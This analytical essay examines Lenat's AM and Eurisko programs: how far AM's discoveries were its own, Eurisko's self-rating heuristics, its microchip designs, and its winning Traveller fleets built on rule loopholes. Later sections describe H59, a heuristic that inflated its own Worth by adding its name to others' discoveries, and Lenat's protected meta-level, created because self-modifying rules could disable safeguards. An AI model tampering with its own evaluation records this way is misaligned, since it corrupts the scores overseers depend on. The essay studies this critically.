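Lenat's choice of starting concepts also contributed to AM's results. AM represented numbers as bags of T's, and bags were among the concepts he had given it. Sets would not have worked, since a set of five T's is just a set containing one. By 1983 Lenat accepted that "little significance can be attached" to AM's discovery of arithmetic, because it already had the natural way to represent numbers. He therefore recommended that others avoid well-developed fields, where people have already found good ways to write down what they know. A program that starts with these will look better at discovery than it is.

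Canonize, the operation that turned collections of the same size into identical bags of T's, raises a similar doubt. Lenat had insisted on general heuristics, but AM's number theory depended on this operation, and Haase points out that AM used it successfully only once, for the step from bags to numbers. Canonize could recognise only a handful of differences between collections, such as a different order or an added item. Once it had removed these, the bags had no structure left for it to work on.

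Lenat also supplied the names. He called AM's concept of bags containing only T's "Numbers". In Haase's view, Lenat made the connection between these bags and the idea of number. AM had stored particular tokens and had no concept of all the collections that share a size. Lenat and Brown themselves asked "where the meaning really resides" in what such programs discover. Naming a concept does not change its definition, and the pattern AM found in numbers with three divisors would hold under any label. But someone who reads "Primes" in the printout thinks of what they already know about primes, and can easily credit the program with knowing it too.

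Sources differ even on how AM found the primes, its best-known discovery. Lenat's printed record shows AM finding them as an extreme case of "Divisors-of". Haase, a careful reader who had worked on rebuilding the program, credits a different heuristic, which detected that some factorizations of numbers are pairs and made a concept of those. AM may have done both in different runs, but the discrepancy makes it harder to assign credit to particular rules.

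How much this takes away from AM depends on how the program is judged. In *Evaluating AM* (1978), a version of a thesis chapter, Lenat asks whether to judge it by what it produced, by the quality of the path it took, or by the difference between what it started with and what it derived. His own contributions count most against AM by the last standard. They also leave open a worry he raised in 1983, that his heuristics might be known mathematics in disguise and might have seemed obvious to him because mathematics had shaped his intuition, though he strongly believed this was not so. The geometry experiment, in which rules written for sets worked on triangles, supports him, although geometry is old mathematics too.

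### What remains for interestingness

A program's skill at judging ideas is hard to see when most of the candidates are good. Suppose a program always approves 80 per cent of good ideas and 20 per cent of bad ones. If two in three candidates are good, 89 per cent of the ideas it approves will be good. If one in ten is good, only 31 per cent will be, although the program is just as skilled. Lenat estimated that one in 500 of the plausible candidates in Eurisko's microchip work was an interesting device, and at that rate less than 1 per cent of the approved ideas would be good.

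About two thirds of the concepts AM defined were acceptable by Lenat's lenient standard. With so many acceptable concepts, even interestingness ratings of very modest quality could have looked impressive. The same ratings could have appeared to fail later, once longer definitions had lowered the share of good candidates. This explanation fits AM's best run at least as well as the idea that the ratings got worse.

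Judgements of interest had already influenced what AM created, however, so the two thirds does not measure the generator alone. AM's rule for composing two operations required both to have high Worth. Without such conditions AM would have produced far more combinations, and presumably a smaller share of good ones. Lenat's trial with random choice from the whole agenda also suggests that judgements of interest helped, though it was not a clean test. Even the drastic slowdown in that trial is compatible with Dietterich's prediction that blind search would be slower but still feasible.

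The ratings therefore probably deserve some credit for keeping AM close to concepts that had already proved productive. There is much less reason to think they could separate a valuable idea from many poor ones, because AM seldom had to do this. Lenat could have tested this by keeping the operators and starting concepts fixed, removing the interestingness rules one group at a time, and comparing the results for short and long definitions.

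## How did Eurisko rate its own heuristics, and what did it achieve?

Lenat built Eurisko on the assumption that a program can study heuristics as it would any other subject. In a draft from December 1980, he argued that if heuristics can guide a program through mathematics, they can also guide it towards better heuristics, without a special class of rules. One of his examples was a rule for specializing anything complex by finding the part that uses the most resources and replacing it with several more specialized alternatives. A program could apply this rule to a laboratory procedure, a mathematical function or another heuristic. He admitted that it was a considerable assumption that one control loop could manage both work in a subject like mathematics and the search for better heuristics.

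### Why heuristics could not at first improve heuristics

An example about chemical spills helps explain why the first altered heuristics, from 1976 on, were useless or worse. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, imagines a program with three rules, each recommending lime for a spill of a particular acid. If the lime runs out, an obvious change is to replace "lime" with "lye" in all three. The new rules work for acetic and hydrochloric acid, because lye neutralizes acid too. The rule for sulphuric acid fails, because lime also reacts with that acid to form an insoluble compound that settles out, and lye doesn't. The three rules look alike, so a program that edits their text can't tell which one will fail unless someone has recorded why each calls for lime.

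Eurisko's early heuristics gave the program no such information. Many had an IF or THEN part containing more than a page of Lisp code that was opaque to the program. Lenat did not consider changing this representation until 1979. He then looked through the IF and THEN parts for recurring code. For example, many rules printed a message near the end of their work, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint, moved the printing commands there, and left out the details they all shared. He repeated this process until no general IF or THEN slot remained, which shrank the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. If a piece of code fitted none of the existing slots, he took that as a sign that a new kind of slot was needed, and Eurisko later did the same.

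The slots helped because the program could predict what kind of content each one held. The code in the slot ThenDefineNewConcepts always consisted of calls that created and filled in new units, and it took about ten seconds per unit. A change that kept to this pattern usually produced a rule that worked.

Lenat had concluded that AM succeeded because short Lisp programs happened to suit mathematics. For Eurisko, he deliberately developed a language suited to heuristics, in which small changes to them usually made sense. The program's later successes therefore owe something to his choice of slots in that language. Even with these slots, a surprising share of Eurisko's attempts to generalize a heuristic produced one that behaved just like the original.

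### How the program chose its work

Eurisko's control loop had three levels. The program first chose a topic, such as games or number theory, and worked on it for a few minutes to several days. Within the topic it chose a task, and within the task it chose heuristics to run. Each topic had its own agenda, which kept the program from switching topics whenever the current one became dull for a while, a problem AM had needed a patch to avoid.

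Before starting the top task on an agenda, Eurisko rechecked the reasons for doing it, since they might be out of date. If the task's priority fell below that of the next one, the program put it back and looked at the next. The reasons for a task hardly ever grew stronger while it waited, so Eurisko did not need to recheck the whole list.

The program then collected the heuristics attached to the concept at hand and to its generalizations. Other things being equal, it gave priority to rules that were more specific, ran faster, asked the user fewer questions or had a higher Worth, so a heuristic's rating affected its chances of being used. Lenat had not separated out the rules that could run on other rules, but Eurisko eventually did, mainly for what he calls aesthetic reasons. It kept the distinction because it detected that these rules took much longer to run on other rules than on ordinary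 concepts. To test a new rule, the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts with it, so evidence about a heuristic took much longer to gather than evidence about a number or a ship.

### Two ratings for one unit

Eurisko rated units from 0 to 1000, as AM had rated concepts, but many units had two ratings. Worth was the value of the thing the unit described, and MyWorth was the value of the unit itself as part of the program. The prefix "My" also referred to the unit itself in other slots. EnergyGun, the unit for a weapon in the war game, had Lenat's name in its MyCreator slot because he had typed the unit in on 4 June 1981. A Creator slot would have named whoever invented energy guns in the game's imaginary world.

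EnergyGun's two ratings, Worth and MyWorth, both started at 500. MyWorth fell to 400 after Eurisko looked for analogies between energy guns and other weapons and found little. Worth fell to 100 over many simulated battles, because a ship could buy enough armour to be immune to energy guns. Once almost all ships had such armour, the ships that relied on energy guns lost.

Eurisko also concluded from this that a weapon that can't hit anything at one of the game's two ranges is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat describes this heuristic as correct but reached by mistake. Energy guns do have that limitation, but they were losing because of armour. The battles had produced a reasonable rating for the weapon without identifying the reason for it.

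MyWorth reflected how compact a unit was, how little computing time it had wasted, how many interesting analogies it had led to and how many of the changes made to it had been fruitful. Lenat gives no formula for combining these. The two ratings are also harder to distinguish for a heuristic than for a gun, because a heuristic's whole purpose is to be useful to the program. Lenat generally speaks of a heuristic's Worth.

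### The records behind the ratings

Eurisko kept records that let Lenat trace what became of each heuristic's results, which he had been unable to do in AM. When a heuristic finished running, the program recorded the time and memory it had used and the units it had created. Each unit made by a heuristic named that heuristic in its MyCreator slot and pointed to the task during which it was made. The rule that listed itself as a co-discoverer of other rules' findings exploited this kind of record. Eurisko also recorded when it had worked on each task, for what reasons and with what results. For heuristics that proposed conjectures, two more slots recorded how often the part that proposed them had run and how often it had failed with an error.

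These records could lead Eurisko to replace a rule with a better version. One heuristic, R26, looked for a concept with unusually interesting contents in a usually dull slot, and proposed a new concept with those contents moved to a more important slot. When Eurisko applied R26 to R26 itself, the dull slot was the one recording whether a rule needs plenty of time. This slot hardly matters for most rules, but R26 was very slow and generated a great many possibilities. Eurisko therefore made a copy of R26 that counted as relevant only when there was time to spare. The copy gained Worth as the original lost it, and Eurisko eventually archived the original.

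Eurisko could run Lenat's very general methods, such as generating possibilities and testing them, as heuristics. Few ever produced a useful result, so their Worths stayed fairly low.

### One failed change to a heuristic

Lenat traces one unsuccessful change involving a heuristic called H12, whose advice he doesn't describe. Eurisko had used H12 many times, which triggered its rule for generalizing operators with a good record. The rule put a task on an agenda, and Eurisko later carried it out.

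H12 had two tests for deciding when to run, a quick check of whether it might be relevant and a more careful check of whether it was. The quick check joined several conditions with AND. Eurisko created a new heuristic, H12′, that joined them with OR, so meeting any one condition was enough.

H12′ passed the quick check much more often than H12, but it passed the careful check no more often. The looser quick check had only let through more unsuitable cases, which the careful check then rejected. The new quick check was not noticeably faster either, so Eurisko deleted H12′.

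It then wrote several heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in an IF slot, another was never to generalize the slot for the quick check, and a third was never to change the main connective in any slot. All three are much too sweeping to conclude from a single failure. The program allowed for this by giving each rule only some chance of being obeyed and recording how it performed. It eventually kept the first rule and a variant of the second.

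This is the best example in Lenat's papers of how credit assignment was meant to work in Eurisko. The program proposed a change, measured its effect, removed it and tested the lessons before keeping them. However, Lenat selected this single case, and he gives no count of how often such lessons improved later work.

### Mathematics, Lisp and microchips

In mathematics, Eurisko started with AM's concepts from set theory. Its 50 heuristics covered most of what AM's 243 did. Lenat had condensed the set with help from W. W. Bledsoe and Herbert Simon. Eurisko reproduced many of AM's results. It spent about half its time defining useful concepts, a quarter on awful ones, and a quarter trying to create new heuristics and slots.

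Lenat gives figures for about 500 hours of running, with some 200 mathematical concepts in the system. Eurisko considered another thousand and rated 200 of them interesting, and people who inspected these agreed. He doesn't say whether anyone checked the other 800 for good ideas the program had missed. The 200 included 11 valuable new heuristics, about one for every 45 hours of computing, and 7 useful new types of slot, 4 of which applied only to heuristics.

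One new heuristic was to look for a fast way to compute an inverse function before using it even once. Eurisko reached this after finding that it could multiply quickly but took a long time to list the factorizations of a number. The advice is sensible, but it concerns efficient computing in general. Lenat reports with regret that Eurisko found no powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory, the kind he had said AM lacked. He suggests that mathematicians had already found whatever a shallow search could reach, or that he had stored the mathematics too rigidly.

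The companion paper describes a more striking case of one heuristic generating others. Lenat gave Eurisko a very general rule about slots that can hold the same type of thing. Eurisko applied it to functions with two inputs and produced the advice to study what happens when both inputs are equal, which turns multiplication into squaring. But Lenat had already written this heuristic by hand for AM. The example shows that Eurisko could derive a good rule from a more general one, but it is weaker evidence that Eurisko could find a good rule nobody had thought of.

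Eurisko also studied Lisp, the language it ran in, where other people could easily check its results. Lisp has two common tests of equality: EQ checks whether two things are the same object in memory, and EQUAL, which is usually slower, checks whether their contents match. Eurisko conjectured that anything passing EQ would also pass EQUAL, and tried running EQ first to save time. To Lenat's surprise, this worked, because that version of Lisp had a small bug that made EQUAL needlessly slow. The bug was fixed immediately. Eurisko then tried swapping the two tests in its own code. This occasionally improved the code, but most of the replacements of EQUAL with EQ were bugs.

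Microchip design took about ten times as much computing as the war game, or more than ten thousand hours. Lenat worked with James Gibbons, a Stanford engineer, on three-dimensional circuits. At first Eurisko combined materials and electric fields, and it soon arrived at well-known devices, such as a standard transistor type, because, Lenat explains, these were short expressions in the language he and his colleagues had given it. They then moved to a higher level of description and left Gibbons to work out how to build whatever looked promising. Even among plausible candidates, only about one in 500 was interesting. One successful device, which Eurisko designed using a heuristic about symmetry, performed two logical operations at once with just seven small regions of material.

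Interestingness had a clearer meaning in chip design than in mathematics. A device could earn it by doing a known job with less space, less power or fewer parts. But the measurement depended on the accuracy of the program's model of a chip. One definition first checked that a position was inside the grid and then examined its neighbours. A heuristic that splits definitions at the word AND kept only the second step. Without the first, cells at the right-hand edge counted those at the left-hand edge as neighbours, and Eurisko produced a remarkably small memory cell. The design works if it is built as a Möbius strip, a strip whose ends are joined after a half-twist.

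### Designing a fleet

Eurisko's best-known success came in Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in the science-fiction series Traveller. Each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, following more than a hundred pages of rules. Players choose about fifty features for each ship, such as armour, engines and weapons. With ten options for each feature, a single ship has 10<sup>50</sup> possible designs. Battles require little tactical skill, so the better fleet usually wins.

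Lenat had never played the game. He typed in 146 units describing it and gave Eurisko a starting fleet of about twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. The game's designers had modelled the problem on a computer and concluded that this kind of fleet was best.

Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle between two versions and looked for differences that might explain the result. It turned each difference into a possible design rule and discarded any rule that conflicted with the records of earlier battles. If several rules remained, it built new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. If fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, it kept all the rules involved at a somewhat lower Worth and tried a very different fleet next.

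The changes were random at first. Eurisko gradually learned that more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour were improvements, and used these lessons to guide further changes. It also found a broader rule, that the best choice in this game was usually near an extreme but not at it.

Other discoveries were accidents. In one battle, a lifeboat was the only survivor of a poor fleet, and it was so small and agile that the enemy could not hit it, round after round. Eurisko made such a ship a standard part of its fleets and began searching for something that could destroy one. It found a slow, unarmoured ship with a single enormous accelerator gun, which was useless against normal opponents but just accurate enough to hit a lifeboat.

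According to Johnson, Eurisko fought some 10,000 simulated battles before the first tournament. Lenat puts the computing time for the project at 1,300 hours, with battles lasting from 2 to 30 minutes. If these figures cover the same work, battles averaged just under eight minutes, which is within Lenat's range.

A gaming magazine published the 1981 fleet, and players later discussed it on a mailing list. The listing in *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet*, by Munn, Clark and colleagues, contains 96 ships:

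| Class | Number | Tons each | Crew | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | 131 | heavy armour and many small missile batteries |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | 170 | apparently a tanker, but well armed |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | missing | one large gun and little mobility |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | 263 | one enormous accelerator gun |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | 19 | very agile "lifeboat" |
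| Bee | 3 | 99 | 2 | small fighter |

### The tournaments of 1981 and 1982

Lenat entered the fleet in a tournament in San Mateo, California, over the July 4 weekend of 1981. He describes a typical battle against 20 large ships. After one exchange of fire, the enemy had 15 ships left and Eurisko had 81. After the second, the enemy had 11 and Eurisko 70, and after two more, the enemy had 1 and Eurisko 46. A fifth exchange destroyed the last enemy ship. Later opponents saw the pattern and resigned early, one of them without firing a shot.

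The opponent in the final had a similar fleet of heavily armoured ships, but no lifeboat and nothing that could hit one. Lenat explained that if he began to lose, he would leave a lifeboat in front, withdraw the other ships, repair them and start again, as often as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

Many of the fleet's strengths came from oddities in the rules. When a ship took a crew hit, its crew fell to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, which was still enough for the ship to fight at full strength.

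Another oddity made energy guns useful. A hit on a ship's last battery of a given type weakened that battery by one step instead of destroying it, so a single battery could absorb several hits that would otherwise have damaged something more important. Each of the 75 main ships carried one battery of lasers and one of energy guns, although EnergyGun had a Worth of only 100. That rating reflected the gun's value as a weapon, and a single number could not also express its value for absorbing hits.

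The organisers changed the rules for 1982, banning repairs among other things. This made Eurisko's specific design rules mostly useless, but the general ones, such as the rule about near-extremes, still applied. The new fleet consisted mainly of very fast ships with no armour. It also won, and its last opponent again resigned without firing. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stayed away.

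### How much of the win was Eurisko's?

Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 per cent, and said neither could have won alone. After about every twelve hours of running, he checked the program, removed heuristics he considered wrong or undesirable, and rewarded those he "understood and liked". By his account, Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them.

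Lenat describes one idea whose power Eurisko did not recognise. Fleets normally used carriers to bring fighters to the battle, but Eurisko came up with fighters that could make the journey alone and drop the extra equipment on arrival. The idea of using warships as fuel tankers came from the old heuristic about equal inputs, which in this setting suggested giving one ship two roles. Lenat writes that it "caused us to consider" the possibility, so it is unclear how much of the work Eurisko did and how much people did.

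The 60 to 40 split is an untested impression. A second fleet that Lenat designed without Eurisko, or that Eurisko designed without his morning checks, would have shown what each contributed. The runner-up in 1981 brought a similar but less extreme fleet, which makes it harder to argue that the main idea required a program like Eurisko.

### What the players say

The best evidence from outside Lenat's group comes from Housman, who ran tournament play. His *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982) reported that "rocks" had won in 1981 rather than sleek warships, and that the nuclear missile was the best weapon. The rocks were ships made from hollowed-out asteroids, like the 75 in Lenat's fleet. Housman also complained about impossible-to-hit ships, unrealistically fast repairs, and players who bought single batteries just to absorb damage. He doesn't mention Lenat or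 Eurisko, but he confirms that several of the loopholes were real and writes as if various players were using them.

Lenat probably had a good idea, months before the 1982 tournament, of which loopholes the organisers wanted to close. The surviving copy of the draft dates from 4 February, five months before the tournament, and comes from what appears to be Lenat's own directory on a Stanford computer. He told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament, and those rules may have differed from the draft.

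The title of national champion also needs qualifying. A hobbyist's blog post, *Note to Self* (2025), lists three Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments in 1981, in California, New Jersey and Wisconsin, each with a different winner. There was no play-off, but the blogger thinks Lenat would have won one because the other winners had conventional fleets. This fits poorly with Housman's remark about rocks.

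Other players have compared Lenat's stories with the rulebooks. In *Eurisko and TCS*, an online discussion started by Pete, one player objects to Lenat's account of damaged ships that sank themselves in 1982 to avoid slowing the fleet. The published rules didn't provide for this, so it would have needed a special tournament rule or a referee's decision. Another argues that the 1981 fleet should never have qualified, because it could reach the battle only with disposable fuel tanks. A third replies by quoting the entry conditions, which required a fleet to be able to make the journey but didn't mention leaving again. The same conditions allowed 200 pilots, whereas Lenat had presented 96 ships as just short of a legal limit of 100, and *Note to Self* also gives a limit of 100 pilots.

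The published fleet doesn't match his descriptions in every detail either. No listed class has a crew of 101, though one figure is missing and Lenat doesn't say which year's ships used that trick. He describes the lifeboat as unarmed, and the one in the simulated battle as unarmoured, but the design code for the Wasp gives it heavy armour and a missile battery. Eurisko or Lenat may have added these later, perhaps because a fleet that could no longer fire would lose automatically. A listing of the 1982 fleet would help settle these questions, but the blogger could not find one.

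None of these critics says they attended either tournament, and some of their memories are clearly unreliable. One contributor to *Eurisko & Trillion Credit Squadron Tournaments*, a discussion begun by doomhunk, swaps the two fleets, putting the fast ships in 1981 and the armoured ones in 1982. Others there disagree about whether the organisers banned Lenat or persuaded him to stop. In October 1982, three months after his second win, Lenat wrote that he looked forward to the 1983 tournament, so any request to stay away probably came later. Lenat may have misremembered too. In Malcolm Gladwell's 2009 *New Yorker* article, he described the armoured 1981 ships as having no defence at all.

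The published fleet and Housman's complaints are fairly strong evidence for the 1981 victory and the general nature of the loopholes. Almost all the evidence for the 1982 fleet, the mass resignations and the threat to end the tournaments is Lenat's own account.

### Battles as a score

The results of the war game's simulated battles could contradict Eurisko's heuristics, since a design they predicted would do well might lose. AM had no such test of whether its rules were right when they rated a concept as interesting. Eurisko could also repeat the test thousands of times and change one feature at a time, as it did when it built fleets to compare rival design rules.

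Eurisko still ran these battles itself, on a simulator made from units that Lenat had typed in. An error in the simulator could have rewarded a worthless fleet, much as an error in the model of a chip produced the Möbius memory cell. The tournament, with human opponents and referees, was an external check that the program could not alter, and the fleet won there too.

This check tested the fleets directly but the heuristics that produced them only indirectly. A heuristic's rating also depended on how much computing it used and on the rewards Lenat gave in the mornings. A victory could also support a mistaken rule, as when the program wrongly attributed the failure of energy guns to their range.

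The battles also measured only success under the game's rules. Lenat accepted that little of what Eurisko found would apply to real ships, and thought its lack of common sense had helped, because it had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like. He wanted to win the tournament, so he could count the loopholes as successes. If he had wanted good warships, adding two spare crew members to a ship to exploit a rounding rule would have been measure gaming, which means raising a score by permitted moves that do not serve the score's purpose. The simulator would have given the ship the same score whichever goal he had.

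## How did a heuristic raise its own Worth?

Eurisko rated a fleet by simulating battles, but a heuristic's Worth depended partly on records of what the heuristic had discovered. Heuristics could edit those records, and one heuristic, H59, raised its own Worth almost to the maximum by doing so.

### Lenat's account

Lenat describes H59 in a single paragraph of his 1983 paper on Eurisko. It was one of the first heuristics the program created, and its Worth quickly reached 999 out of 1000. Lenat was excited, but when he examined the rule he could not see what made it so valuable. He had to monitor it closely to learn that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the conjecture's discoverers.

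This was score tampering, which means raising a score by altering the record or the code that produces it. H59 could raise its Worth without discovering anything, whereas Eurisko's ships with two spare crew members exploited an oddity in the war game's rules but still had to win their battles.

Lenat doesn't print H59's code or the formula that turned discoveries into Worth. He also doesn't say which heuristic created H59, what subject Eurisko was working on at the time, how long the rule ran before he understood it, whether the real discoverers lost any credit, or what he did with H59 afterwards.

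H59's number may indicate when the rule was created. Lenat wrote H61, H62 and H63 by hand to manage the war game's simulated battles, and he was typing in units for that game in June 1981. If the heuristics were numbered in order, H59 was slightly older and came from work on an earlier subject. That would fit with the fifty heuristics Lenat supplied for mathematics, since the first machine-made ones would have come soon after number 50. But nothing in the paper confirms that the numbers ran in order.

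### How the credit probably worked

The rise to 999 makes sense if Eurisko kept a list of each result's discoverers, raised the Worth of the heuristics on that list when the result was good, ran heuristics with high Worth more often, and let any heuristic write to the list. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

Eurisko recorded each unit's creator in its MyCreator slot. Lenat describes this slot as holding one name, yet H59 became "one of the discoverers", so conjectures must have had room for several names, in that slot or another.

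The only evidence that listed heuristics gained Worth is that H59 did. Lenat never describes this step.

It is better documented that Worth affected which heuristics Eurisko used, though the effect may have been weak, because Worth was only one of several grounds for choosing a heuristic. A high Worth could also have made H59 an excellent candidate for Eurisko's rule about generalizing successful operators. The program could then have spent hours producing variants of H59, which did nothing useful. Lenat doesn't say whether this happened.

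To write to the list, Eurisko used PUT, its function for storing a value in a slot, which took a justification along with the value. The justification concerned accuracy, for example whether the program had calculated the value quickly from rough figures. Lenat mentions no check on which heuristics were allowed to change which slots.

Eurisko kept a separate record of the units each heuristic had created. Checking the conjectures' lists of discoverers against that record could have exposed H59, which had created none of the conjectures that listed it. Nothing suggests that Eurisko ever made this comparison, and a heuristic could probably have altered the record of created units as well.

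Lenat doesn't explain how H59 arose, but a small change to an ordinary heuristic may have been enough. A heuristic for making conjectures would look for a pattern, state a conjecture and record its own name as the discoverer. A copy that kept only the last step would behave much like H59. Eurisko routinely generalized definitions by deleting parts of them. The language that let small changes produce useful heuristics probably made rules like H59 easy to produce too.

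### An invented example

Lenat never published Eurisko's update rule, so this one is made up for illustration. Suppose every heuristic starts with a Worth of 500. When a conjecture turns out to be good, each heuristic listed as a discoverer gains one fifth of the difference between its current Worth and 1000. When a conjecture turns out to be bad, each listed heuristic loses one fifth of its current Worth.

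Four ordinary heuristics each make four conjectures per round, of which only the third is good. H59 makes no conjectures, but it adds its name to all four good ones.

| Conjectures so far | Worth of each ordinary heuristic | Worth of H59 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 16 | 365 | 795 |
| 32 | 309 | 916 |
| 48 | 287 | 966 |
| 112 | 271 | 999 |

H59 adds its name to a conjecture only after the conjecture has been rated good, so its name never appears on a failure. An ordinary heuristic is named before the rating, and would have to produce 28 good conjectures in a row to reach the same Worth from the same starting point.

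H59's success also doesn't depend on the quality of the program's work. If only one conjecture in a hundred were good, the ordinary heuristics' average Worth would fall to about 10. H59 would still reach 999 after 28 good conjectures, although the program would take longer to find them.

In this version, H59 does not lower the Worth of the other heuristics. It would if discoverers shared the credit, so that when two heuristics were listed on a good conjecture, the Worth of each moved only a tenth of the way to 1000. The ordinary heuristics would then settle at about 148 instead of 271. H59 would still reach 999, but after about twice as many good conjectures. If Eurisko's real formula was similar to this one, H59 would have lowered the Worth of the productive heuristics, and the program might have used them less or deleted them.

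H59 could have done some harm even without taking credit from other rules. Lenat kept records of authorship so that heuristics could look for regularities, for instance among everything a particular new rule had produced. Any search for what Eurisko's best conjectures had in common would have found H59.

Lenat caught the rule because its rating was so high that he wanted to know why. He might never have noticed a heuristic that attached its name to an occasional good result and rose from 500 to 650, so the episode doesn't show how common such rules were in Eurisko.

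### Why Lenat protected part of the code

Lenat found it particularly difficult to stop heuristics from adding their names to results they had not produced. Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, so they would also have had access to any safeguard.

If Lenat had written the safeguard as another heuristic to remove false names from the lists, it would have been a unit like any other, and other heuristics could have edited it, lowered its Worth or deleted it. Putting it in the program's underlying Lisp functions might not have protected it either, because about half of Eurisko's own functions had units describing them, which Lenat had added so that the program could monitor and modify its own behaviour. Eurisko had already rewritten bits of its code by swapping one equality test for another.

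Eurisko could have disabled the safeguard by chance. It made many changes to its rules and code, and there was no reason to keep most of the bad ones. But a change that disabled the safeguard would have let rules like H59 gain Worth again, and a high Worth was a reason to keep a rule.

Eurisko's experiments with Lisp caused a similar problem. Once the program had discovered the concept of an atom, one of Lisp's basic objects, it could overwrite atoms' data and so wreck the environment it was running in. Lenat writes that this was then hard to prevent.

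His argument is about what the design allowed, and he doesn't report that any heuristic disabled a safeguard. Eurisko programmed poorly, and its attempts to improve its own control loop always ended in bugs, so an ordinary check might have lasted for some time. But Lenat left the program running overnight, often on several machines, which gave it many chances to get past a check that usually held.

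Lenat's eventual solution was to put a little of the code in a separate layer, which he called a "meta-level", where Eurisko's heuristics couldn't change it. He doesn't say what it contained. H59 had changed the lists of discoverers used to calculate Worth, not the code that did the calculation, so protecting that code alone would not have stopped it. The protected code would also have had to write the lists itself, or check each name before accepting it. Lenat gives no results from running Eurisko with the new layer, so there is no way to tell how well it worked.

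The protected layer departed from Lenat's policy of leaving even the control loop open to change and treating all rules alike. But in the same paper he says that a distinction is worth drawing when it brings some advantage, and this one did. He may also have lost little by adding the layer. If it covered parts of the control loop, it removed a freedom that Eurisko had never used well.

### The rule that condemned machine-made rules

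After the story of H59, Lenat describes a bug he considers even stranger. During what he calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment" by Eurisko, a heuristic appeared for eliminating all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. The new heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to choose it as one of the first to eliminate, which ended the problem.

Lenat writes that this was lucky, and he was right. If Eurisko had had 20 machine-made heuristics and deleted them in random order, this one would have had a 15 per cent chance of being among the first three. On average, about half of the others would have been deleted before it. Valuable new heuristics took so long to find that the program could have destroyed weeks of work. Lenat doesn't say how many heuristics it lost.

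To obey the rule, Eurisko had to identify the machine-made heuristics, presumably by checking their MyCreator slots. Both bugs would then have involved the records of authorship. H59 gained Worth by writing to these records, which counted in favor of keeping it. The other heuristic would have relied on them to find the rules it condemned, and it was one of those rules itself.

Johnson mentions another kind of bug, in which a mutated heuristic did little except trigger itself again, putting the program into an infinite loop. Lenat wanted rules to be able to act on themselves, but he had no general way to tell in advance which cases would be useful and which harmful.

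### How the story changed in retelling

Johnson's 1984 article is the account most likely to add reliable detail, since he had interviewed Lenat. He does not name H59, but he says that the rule wrote its name in MyCreator slots and that Lenat noticed its Worth rising during a single run. He also says that it performed no useful function, and he ends by saying that it had, in effect, "learned how to cheat". Johnson says the rule searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth, whereas Lenat mentions only conjectures. The two accounts may not conflict, because Eurisko could store a conjecture as a unit too. Johnson leaves out the 999 and, more importantly, the protected layer, so his readers see an amusing mishap and do not learn that Lenat had to change the program's design.

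A page about Eurisko on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, changes the story in other ways. Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox, three of its editors, compare some of Eurisko's heuristics to viruses and describe one that named itself as the creator of other useful heuristics. In Lenat's paper, H59 attached itself to conjectures instead. Taking credit for other heuristics would have been more serious, because it would have corrupted the program's record of where its rules came from. According to the page, the heuristic was used more often as a result. Lenat doesn't say this about H59, but it fits his description of how Eurisko chose rules. The page also places the episode among the war-game runs, but the rule's number makes that doubtful.

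In a 1984 book chapter quoted by Kenyon, Richard Forsyth gives a reason for the second bug. He says Eurisko noticed that human rules tended to be better than its own and concluded that it should delete the machine-made ones. Lenat says only that the heuristic for deleting them came from an ill-advised experiment. Forsyth's reason is believable, because most of Eurisko's early heuristics were worse than Lenat's, but he may have supplied it himself to make sense of the story. He also says that this heuristic was the first machine-made one deleted, whereas Lenat says it was "one of the first".

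WIRED's *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reports Lenat's memory that Eurisko once suggested winning the war game by changing its rules. This is possible, because the rules were units that heuristics could edit like any others. But the evidence for this third incident is weak. The recollection was reported 35 years later, and the story is missing from the 1983 paper, where it would have fitted well beside the two bugs. The article also wrongly describes the 1981 fleet as hundreds of tiny, poorly protected ships, when the published list has 96 ships, most of them heavily armoured.

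### Was H59 cheating?

Lenat calls H59 a "bug" and describes what it did as "finessing" the evaluation. Johnson calls it cheating, which normally means knowingly breaking a rule to gain an advantage. That word fits H59 poorly, because Eurisko had no rule against writing in the list of discoverers. H59, as Lenat describes it, consisted of a condition (a new conjecture has high Worth) and an action (add this name), and nothing in it represented the connection between being on the list and gaining Worth. If Lenat had reversed the formula, so that discoverers of good conjectures lost Worth, H59 would have kept adding its name and its rating would have collapsed.

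Selection explains the high rating better than any purpose in the rule does. Eurisko produced many altered heuristics, rated them and kept those that rated well. Other heuristics determined what to alter and how, so the changes weren't purely random. But there is no sign that any of them predicted that a rule like H59 would receive undeserved credit.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, recalls a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it every day for a month. Evolution had not prepared the bird for bumpers, because it corrects only the weaknesses that animals actually encounter. Omohundro expects a rational self-improving system to look for its weaknesses in advance and remove them, including anything that uses up its resources without serving its goals. H59 was a weakness of this kind, and although Eurisko could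 modify itself, Lenat had to find the problem.

Johnson's word still has some merit. When biologists say that a harmless fly deceives birds by looking like a wasp, they mean that the resemblance persists because of its effect on birds, not that the fly has a plan. H59's Worth likewise rose because of what its action did to the record, which makes the rise different from a stray error that happened to put 999 in the wrong slot.

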